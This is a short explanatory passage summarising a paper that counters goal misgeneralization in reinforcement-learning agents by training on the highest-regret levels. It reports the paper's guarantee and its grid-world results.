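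A more direct approach is to change which situations the agent trains on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* trains agents on the levels where they have the highest regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward they earn. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret wherever that goal conflicts with the intended one, so training emphasizes those levels even if they are rare. The paper proves that an agent cannot misgeneralize in this way if it comes close to minimizing its worst-case expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.
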